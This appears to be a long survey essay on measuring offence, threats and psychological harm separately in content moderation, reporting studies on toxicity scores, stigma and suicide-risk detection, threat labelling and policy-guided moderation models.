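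Even tools with no obvious common source can agree on what to flag. In the 2026 audit, two guard models, one from Alibaba, agreed moderately well with C4's old word list (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 for each). Llama Guard agreed with it less, at 0.25. Annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged in a sample of 500 sentences, so the agreement may not simply mean that the list and the guards both flag pornography. Stranisci and colleagues had, however, weighted the sample towards disagreements between the systems. Where a guard makes the same mistakes as the word list, the list can remove a harmless sentence about sex or gender from the training data, and the guard can then block the model from writing a similar one.

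## Measuring offence, psychological harm and threat separately

An operator can screen text for what its policy forbids rather than for toxicity in general. This means building or buying more than one detector, which would be unnecessary if a toxicity score already identified the forbidden content. Researchers have tested toxicity scores on mental-health stigma and political incivility, and found them a poor substitute for measuring either one directly.

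### A toxicity score as a stand-in

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 news extracts and Reddit posts that mention one of six conditions, including schizophrenia, autism and alcoholism. Psychology researchers found stigma in 87 of them. The team scored all 470 with a toxicity classifier from the company behind Detoxify. Its AUC was 0.60, so a randomly chosen text with stigma outscored a randomly chosen one without it 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

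Baes and colleagues found no significant correlation between toxicity and stigma in their benchmark. In one text, a Reddit user didn't want a woman with a history of alcohol problems anywhere near their family. The post contains no insult or swear word, so a classifier trained on rude comments has little to detect. The benchmark is hard because the researchers picked many texts on which language models disagreed, and their annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of texts.

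A stigma detector wouldn't be safe to use for blocking either. In 15 of the 87 texts, the only stigma was what somebody had felt or suffered. An operator that deleted everything marked "stigma" would delete those texts too.

Incivility is much closer to what Jigsaw designed Perspective to measure. Yet Hartmann and colleagues report that when Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores with human coding of tweets from the US Congress, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which would give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil. So either uncivil tweets were rarer than that, or using the scores was no better than flagging everything. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had already found Perspective inadequate for American news.

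Part of the gap comes from how political scientists define incivility. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) includes "delegitimizing attacks" in its definition, and a politician can make these in polite language, for example by accusing an opponent of stealing an election.

### Threats: a target, an injury and a serious meaning

To recognise a threat, a detector has to identify the target, the intended injury and whether the writer is serious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) turns these criteria into rules for labelling messages to chatbots. A message counts if the user threatens, plans or wishes to commit physical violence against another person, now or in future. The rules exclude fiction, video games, role-play, metaphors, past intentions and violence directed at the chatbot. "I'm going to murder that lasagne" doesn't count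 because it has no human target. "My sister beat me at chess again. I'll strangle her" has a human target and an injury, so a detector can exclude it only by recognising that the writer isn't serious.

The labelling guidelines in *AEGIS* (2024), which describes the guard model of the same name, separate threats from violence in general. The violence category covers any mention of physical force used to cause harm, including a battle scene. A threat must communicate an intent to inflict harm or loss on another person. Because the definition includes loss, it also covers blackmail and other financial threats, much as section 181 of Britain's Online Safety Act does.

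Word lists can't make these distinctions. For *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020), researchers asked threat-assessment professionals with an average of 16 years' experience what they look for in a text, then turned the answers into word lists. Weapons made a usable list, but mentions of a target did not, because they depend too much on the situation. The dictionary therefore covers much of the vocabulary of threats but not who is in danger.

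Requiring all three features greatly reduces false positives. Suppose that for each feature, a detector misses 10% of the texts that have it and wrongly finds it in 20% of those that don't. If the mistakes are independent, the detector catches 0.9³ = 73% of threats and flags only 0.2³ = 0.8% of texts with none of the features. But a joke about strangling one's sister has two of the features, a target and an injury, so the detector would flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16% of such jokes, about 20 times the rate for texts with none.

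Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, had three coders read each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, from Parler (a lightly moderated network popular with the American right) and from a misogynistic forum for "involuntary celibates". They counted "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the writer lived on the other side of the world, because the threat itself can do psychological harm. They didn't count a news report of a shooting. They also didn't count a demand that the United States invade Canada, since an ordinary user can't order an invasion, or a post full of racial slurs that boasted of a theft, because it threatened nobody with force.

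The coders marked 243 posts (0.8%) as violent by majority vote. The share was 1.6% on Parler, 0.7% on the incel forum and 0.1% on Reddit. They disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times the number marked violent. Their agreement score (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48) implies that in more than 600 of these, only one of the three coders saw violence. They disagreed over satire, hypotheticals of the form "if this happens, people should do that", and hyperbole such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate.

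Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts. It classified 73.6% of them correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on both kinds of post, on the full 30,000 it would catch about 179 threats and wrongly flag almost 7,900 harmless posts, or about 44 for every threat caught. The classifier also missed indirect threats, such as political ones that alluded to guillotines.

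A classifier trained on YouTube comments labelled 68% of these posts correctly, so some of what it learned carried over. The YouTube labels also cover expressions of sympathy with violence, which may explain some of the errors.

A language model should handle jokes better than a classifier that counts words. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports consistent results from open models even when dangerous texts are extremely rare. However, it puts self-harm and harm to others in one category, so an operator would still have to work out whether a flagged writer needs comfort or someone else needs protection.

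### Psychological harm: the conversation and the person

A single message rarely contains enough information to show psychological harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) argues that labelling a conversation one turn at a time suits this kind of harm poorly, because the damage depends on the user and builds up over many turns. The paper proposes a more modest measurement, in which a detector marks observable "risk factors" in each of a chatbot's replies and the operator looks at how they accumulate. For example, if a chatbot tells a user once that nobody else understands them, the remark is clumsy sympathy, but a user who hears it every evening may stop calling their friends.

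This approach could reduce over-blocking, since one marked reply in an otherwise harmless conversation needn't trigger any action. But it detects only risky behaviour by the chatbot, not harm to the user. To find out whether the user was hurt, the operator would have to ask them or someone who knows them.

Simulated conversations support the emphasis on accumulation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), concerning behaviour by chatbots increased as conversations went on, earliest when the simulated users sought dependence on the chatbot or glorification of their experiences. Some conversations hardly escalated, and in others the risk rose and then fell. A filter that judged only the first reply would have missed much of this. These patterns may differ with real users, who may push chatbots in other directions and can leave the conversation.

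#### Distress mistaken for danger

A detector may flag people who describe their own distress even when they pose no danger to anyone. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) therefore gives its annotators a label for "safe disclosure", alongside self-harm risk and risk to others. The annotators judge each turn in the context of the conversation so far. An annotator choosing only between "risky" and "not risky" might well mark any talk of despair as risky.

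Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether moderation scores can grade such disclosures. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, each calling for a different response.

| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Concern for someone else, or a general mention of suicide | 127 | Make sure help is available |
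| Ideation | Hopelessness, or a passive wish not to exist | 54 | Talk to the person and plan for their safety |
| Behavior | Active thoughts of suicide, with signs of intent | 123 | Prompt evaluation |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | 212 | Emergency care |

The researchers converted the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service into these levels. The better of their two conversions placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. Nearly two in five people with passive thoughts of death would have set off an emergency response. Krishnan and colleagues point out that an unnecessary response can itself do harm, through an involuntary evaluation or the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk.

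Claude Haiku 4.5, using the psychiatrist's written criteria, graded the posts better than the moderation scores did, with a macro-F1 across the four levels of 0.56 against 0.40. Random guessing got 0.24. The moderation scores did slightly better at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.84. But on a second set of 405 short statements written by clinicians, the moderation scores' F1 fell to about 0.4 on that task too, because they rated too many low-risk statements as high-risk.

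The comparison favours Claude in some ways. One psychiatrist wrote the criteria, the prompt and all 516 labels, so a high score shows agreement with that psychiatrist. Two colleagues relabelled 20 of the posts and never differed by more than one level. The researchers set the cut-offs for one of the conversions by eye, and OpenAI built its service to flag self-harm rather than grade it. An operator that uses the service to decide whom to send to emergency care would still have the problem.

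Training a model for a specific task does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whose therapy transcripts appeared in the previous section, fine-tuned a small model to detect harmful replies by therapists. It caught 51% of them, compared with 9% for OpenAI's service. But its balanced accuracy of 0.58 implies that it also flagged about 35% of the acceptable replies, roughly ten times the rate for OpenAI's service.

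#### The same words to a younger reader

The recipient's age can matter as much as the conversation. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 about remarks that adults had judged acceptable. The remarks came from the participants' own messages and from public datasets, and the participants considered many of them toxic. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7, matched their judgments on only 44% of texts, about the same as a program that passed every text. Its developers had trained it to predict ordinary raters' judgments, so it is unsurprising that its results matched the adults' judgments more closely.

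Li and colleagues report that young people tolerate more from friends than from strangers. This is doubtful because all the remarks counted as harmless in that comparison came from public datasets, and so were treated as coming from strangers. Another result avoids this problem because it covers only remarks that the young people found toxic. They were more likely to rate these remarks as high-risk, meaning likely to cause emotional or physical harm, when they came from family members. A word-based filter would not catch a parent's remark such as "I never thought you'd turn out like this".

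Telling language models the reader's age, gender and other features that mattered to young people's judgements made them better at predicting whether a young person would object to a remark. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% and GPT-4o's from 61% to 68%, though GLM-4 gained less than a point. The same information made some models worse at judging how serious the remark was. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 28% to 14%, and the researchers warn that the extra detail led models to exaggerate risk. An operator that tells a model its readers are young and blocks on the severity rating could therefore over-block.

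### Offence: predicting who would object

Since offence is a reaction, a detector can predict whose reaction it would be. Developers keep each rater's answer together with some facts about the rater, and train a model to predict how a given kind of reader would respond. The operator then combines the predictions according to who actually reads the site. If *w* is a group's share of the audience and *p* the predicted share of that group who would object, then for two groups

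share who object = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂.

Suppose a joke about communion would offend 70% of churchgoers and 10% of everyone else. On a parish noticeboard where 90% of readers go to church, 64% would object. On a comedy forum where 5% do, 13% would object. A classifier trained on ratings from a crowd in which 30% go to church would predict 28% for both, which is too low for the noticeboard and too high for the forum.

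The surveys by Kumar's and Goyal's teams collected the kind of data that such predictions need. But the members of targeted communities who rated reclaimed slurs for Chance's team hardly agreed with one another, so a predicted figure for "Black readers" or "gay readers" could hide as much disagreement as the old average did.

An operator can avoid sorting people into groups by letting each reader adjust their own filter. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, did this by changing the prompt of a general language model. A user could block a new category or unblock an old one with as little as one example or definition. The filter's F1 fell from 88.7% on benchmark texts to 79.5% on real posts from the social network Mastodon, but recovered to 87.5% when the prompt included Mastodon posts with explanations of their labels.

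Personal filters also limit the damage of a mistake, since a post hidden from one reader stays up for everybody else. But they can still hide more than a reader wants. Zhang and colleagues count "negative sentiment" as harmful content, and their definition includes despair. Someone who left that category switched on might miss a friend's post about a terrible week.

A forecast of offence isn't a reason to block content. In some towns, for example, most readers might object to a wedding photograph of two men. Feinberg's test also depends on how easily people can look away and how much the conduct matters to those involved, and a forecast of readers' feelings measures neither. An operator worried about over-blocking can best use the forecast to choose gentler measures, such as a warning label or a less prominent place on the page.

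### One line from support to violence

Separate detectors can score comments on a scale rather than give yes-or-no answers. In *Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) placed 50,000 social media comments on a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech about a group, through neutral remarks, insults and dehumanising language, to calls for violence or genocide. They asked raters ten questions about specific matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation and violence, rather than only whether a comment was hate speech.

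They combined the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. For a yes-or-no question, a simplified version is

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *h* − *d* − *r*.

Here *P* is the chance that a rater says yes, *h* is the comment's position on the line, *d* is how extreme a comment must be before people usually say yes to that question, and *r* is the rater's reluctance to say yes to anything. For a comment at *h* = 2 and an average rater with *r* = 0, the chance of a yes is 73% if the question about insults has *d* = 1, and 27% if the question about violence has *d* = 3. A rater who says yes readily, with *r* = −1, would call the same comment insulting 88% of the time. In the model, that increase comes from the rater's *r*, and the comment's *h* is unchanged.

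Kennedy's scale gives operators a number meant to measure how extreme a comment is, which a toxicity score does not. A mildly rude remark should score below a call for violence even if everyone notices the rudeness, because raters would answer yes to the question about insults but no to the one about killing.

The method assumes that comments which pass the extreme questions usually pass the mild ones too. That is plausible for hatred of a group, but it fails for "Lovely garden. I'll call on Thursday, when your husband is away", which is threatening without being disrespectful. A single scale can therefore grade hate speech but can't replace separate measures of offence and threat. The model also subtracts differences between raters. That makes sense if some raters are simply stricter than others, but it removes the information needed to forecast who would object.

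*HarmPot* (2024) grades texts by how much their danger depends on context. On its scale from 0 to 3, a text gets a 1 if it could lead to violence offline in very few situations, a 2 if in most, and a 3 if in any. A moderator could act on a 3 immediately and check the context of a 1. The garden message would probably get a 1, but so would many texts that use slurs about a community, which puts some offensive language at the low end of a scale for physical danger.

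### Giving the model a written policy

Training a new classifier for every concept is slow, so many operators would prefer to define the concept in writing and have a language model apply the definition. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model for this purpose, in October 2025. Given an operator's policy and a text, it returns a verdict on how the policy applies to the text, along with its reasoning. An operator can edit the policy and use the new version the same day. Ordinary moderation services don't allow this. When Kim and colleagues gave moderation systems one another's category definitions, services such as OpenAI's still applied their own.

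A policy for this purpose has to settle doubtful cases in advance. The incivility study had GPT-4.1 score only the author's manner, from 0 to 3, whether or not the claim was true. Swearing for emphasis scored 1. When two scores seemed to fit, GPT-4.1 had to choose the lower one, which favours missing some incivility over finding it where there is none.

Such rules can greatly change how many texts a model flags. With only a definition of stigma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 102 of the 383 texts without stigma in the collection by Baes and colleagues. When the researchers added examples and the rules their annotators had used for hard cases, that number fell to 47. But the number of texts with stigma that it missed rose from 40 to 56 out of 87, so the model flagged fewer texts overall without clearly getting better at recognising stigma. GPT-5.5 changed less, and even with the rules it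 flagged about 35% of the texts without stigma. One of the texts that models mistook for stigma was a question about whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia.

#### Do models obey a narrower definition?

A model may have learned a meaning of "toxic" from millions of documents. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested what happens when an operator's definition differs from that meaning. They had nine language models label posts from five datasets, first with only the name of the task and then with definitions, examples or both. In some tests, they supplied a definition from another dataset.

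Overall, the models flagged more posts when the definition was broader. They flagged too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, under narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar characteristic. They flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points, under the broadest definitions. An operator that replaces "toxic" with a narrower term can therefore expect fewer flags.

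Individual verdicts were harder to change. Adding definitions and examples corrected 34.8% of the mistakes that the models made when given only the task's name, and 20.8% of the mistakes in which a model had been more than 90% confident. Three rounds of added examples, definitions and requests to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of the models' mistakes. So a model may flag fewer texts under a narrower policy and still flag the particular text that led the operator to rewrite the policy.

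A model that follows instructions readily can also introduce new errors. With one definition of hate speech, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its wrong answers but changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. It was initially right about 78% of the time, so on 1,000 posts it would correct about 162 answers and make about 164 wrong.

The models' confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a moderator therefore won't show an operator that its policy is badly written.

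Some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the datasets. A definition borrowed from a set of Fox News comments gave slightly higher average accuracy than each dataset's own definition (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that raters hadn't always followed the official wording. The models tested, which included Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, were also old by late 2026. The tests didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply written policies and which might be easier to steer.

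Casanova and colleagues suggest a quick check before an operator commits to a model. The operator asks the model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic, then measures how similar the answer is to the policy. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Because this correlation is moderate, the operator would still need to test the model on labelled texts from its own site.

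### One message through a separated pipeline

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) lists examples of what people in danger tell clinicians, including "He says he'll kill me if I leave." Like many threats, this message contains the word "kill", a target and a condition. If a victim of domestic abuse sent it to a support chatbot, a filter with a single score for violence might block it and return an error message.

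A separated pipeline first records the setting, here a private message to a support service. It then runs several checks on the text and assigns an action to each result.

| Question | Answer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Would readers here take offence? | Hardly any | None |
| Does the writer threaten someone? | No, the writer reports another person's threat | Don't block |
| Is the message likely to harm the person who receives it? | No, a chatbot receives it | None |
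| Does the writer seem to be in danger? | Yes | Offer domestic-abuse contacts and alert a trained person |

The most important step is working out who intends the injury. If the partner had written "I'll kill you if you leave" to the victim on the same platform, the answer to the second question would be yes. The platform could then block the message, keep a copy as evidence and ask the victim whether they are safe. It would be hard to separate the two messages using a violence score, because both mention the same killing.

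The first question matters more if the writer swears. "He says he'll bloody kill me" might test positive for profanity, but this pipeline takes no action on profanity. The operator of a children's site could act on it without changing the rule on threats.

The pipeline can still block the wrong person if one detector makes a mistake. If the threat detector misses "He says", the system blocks the victim, as the single score would. One safeguard is to check for people in danger first and require a human decision before blocking anyone the check flags. None of the studies described here compared a pipeline like this with a single toxicity score on the same live traffic, so we don't yet know how many wrongful blocks it would prevent.

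### What separation costs

The first difficulty with measuring the three separately is labelling. Chen and colleagues' coders made 90,000 judgements to find 243 violent posts, or about 370 for each one they found. Labelling psychological harm may require clinicians, whose time costs more than crowdworkers'. Finer categories also leave fewer examples in each. When Baes and colleagues divided stigma into its components, they had one example of social distancing and none of coercion, too few to train or test a detector.

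Misses are also hard to measure when a category is rare. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot whose developer uses a separate classifier for talk of suicide and self-injury. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 conversations, and the paper bounds the rate of missed cases with the "rule of three". If reviewers find no failures in *n* cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.5% of all conversations. If only 1% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts, the system could miss half of them and stay within that bound.

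These detectors also put users' privacy at risk, because the context they need is personal data. Hartmann and colleagues add that publishing who the raters were would let outsiders trace bias but would also expose the raters. An operator can reduce the risk to its users by looking up facts about the sender and recipient only when a text looks like a possible threat, and deleting them once it has made a decision. It would then collect less data about most users, but it would miss threats whose wording raises no suspicion.

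With separate categories, a classifier can also detect a real problem but put it in the wrong category, which can't happen with a single score. Identifying the type of problem seems to be harder than detecting that there is one. When Li and colleagues gave five language models full information about the reader, the best model identified the correct type of toxicity, out of seven, 53% of the time.

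In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), the health technology company Verily reports a test of its own filter that shows the same kind of confusion. Across 1,800 messages, the filter raised seven false alarms when checking for any crisis and 17 when checking specifically for abuse. If a flag for abuse also counts as a flag for a crisis, at least ten of those 17 messages described some other kind of crisis. Such a mistake matters little if the filter only alerts a counsellor, who then reads the message, but a filter that replies automatically could send a suicidal person the number of a women's refuge.
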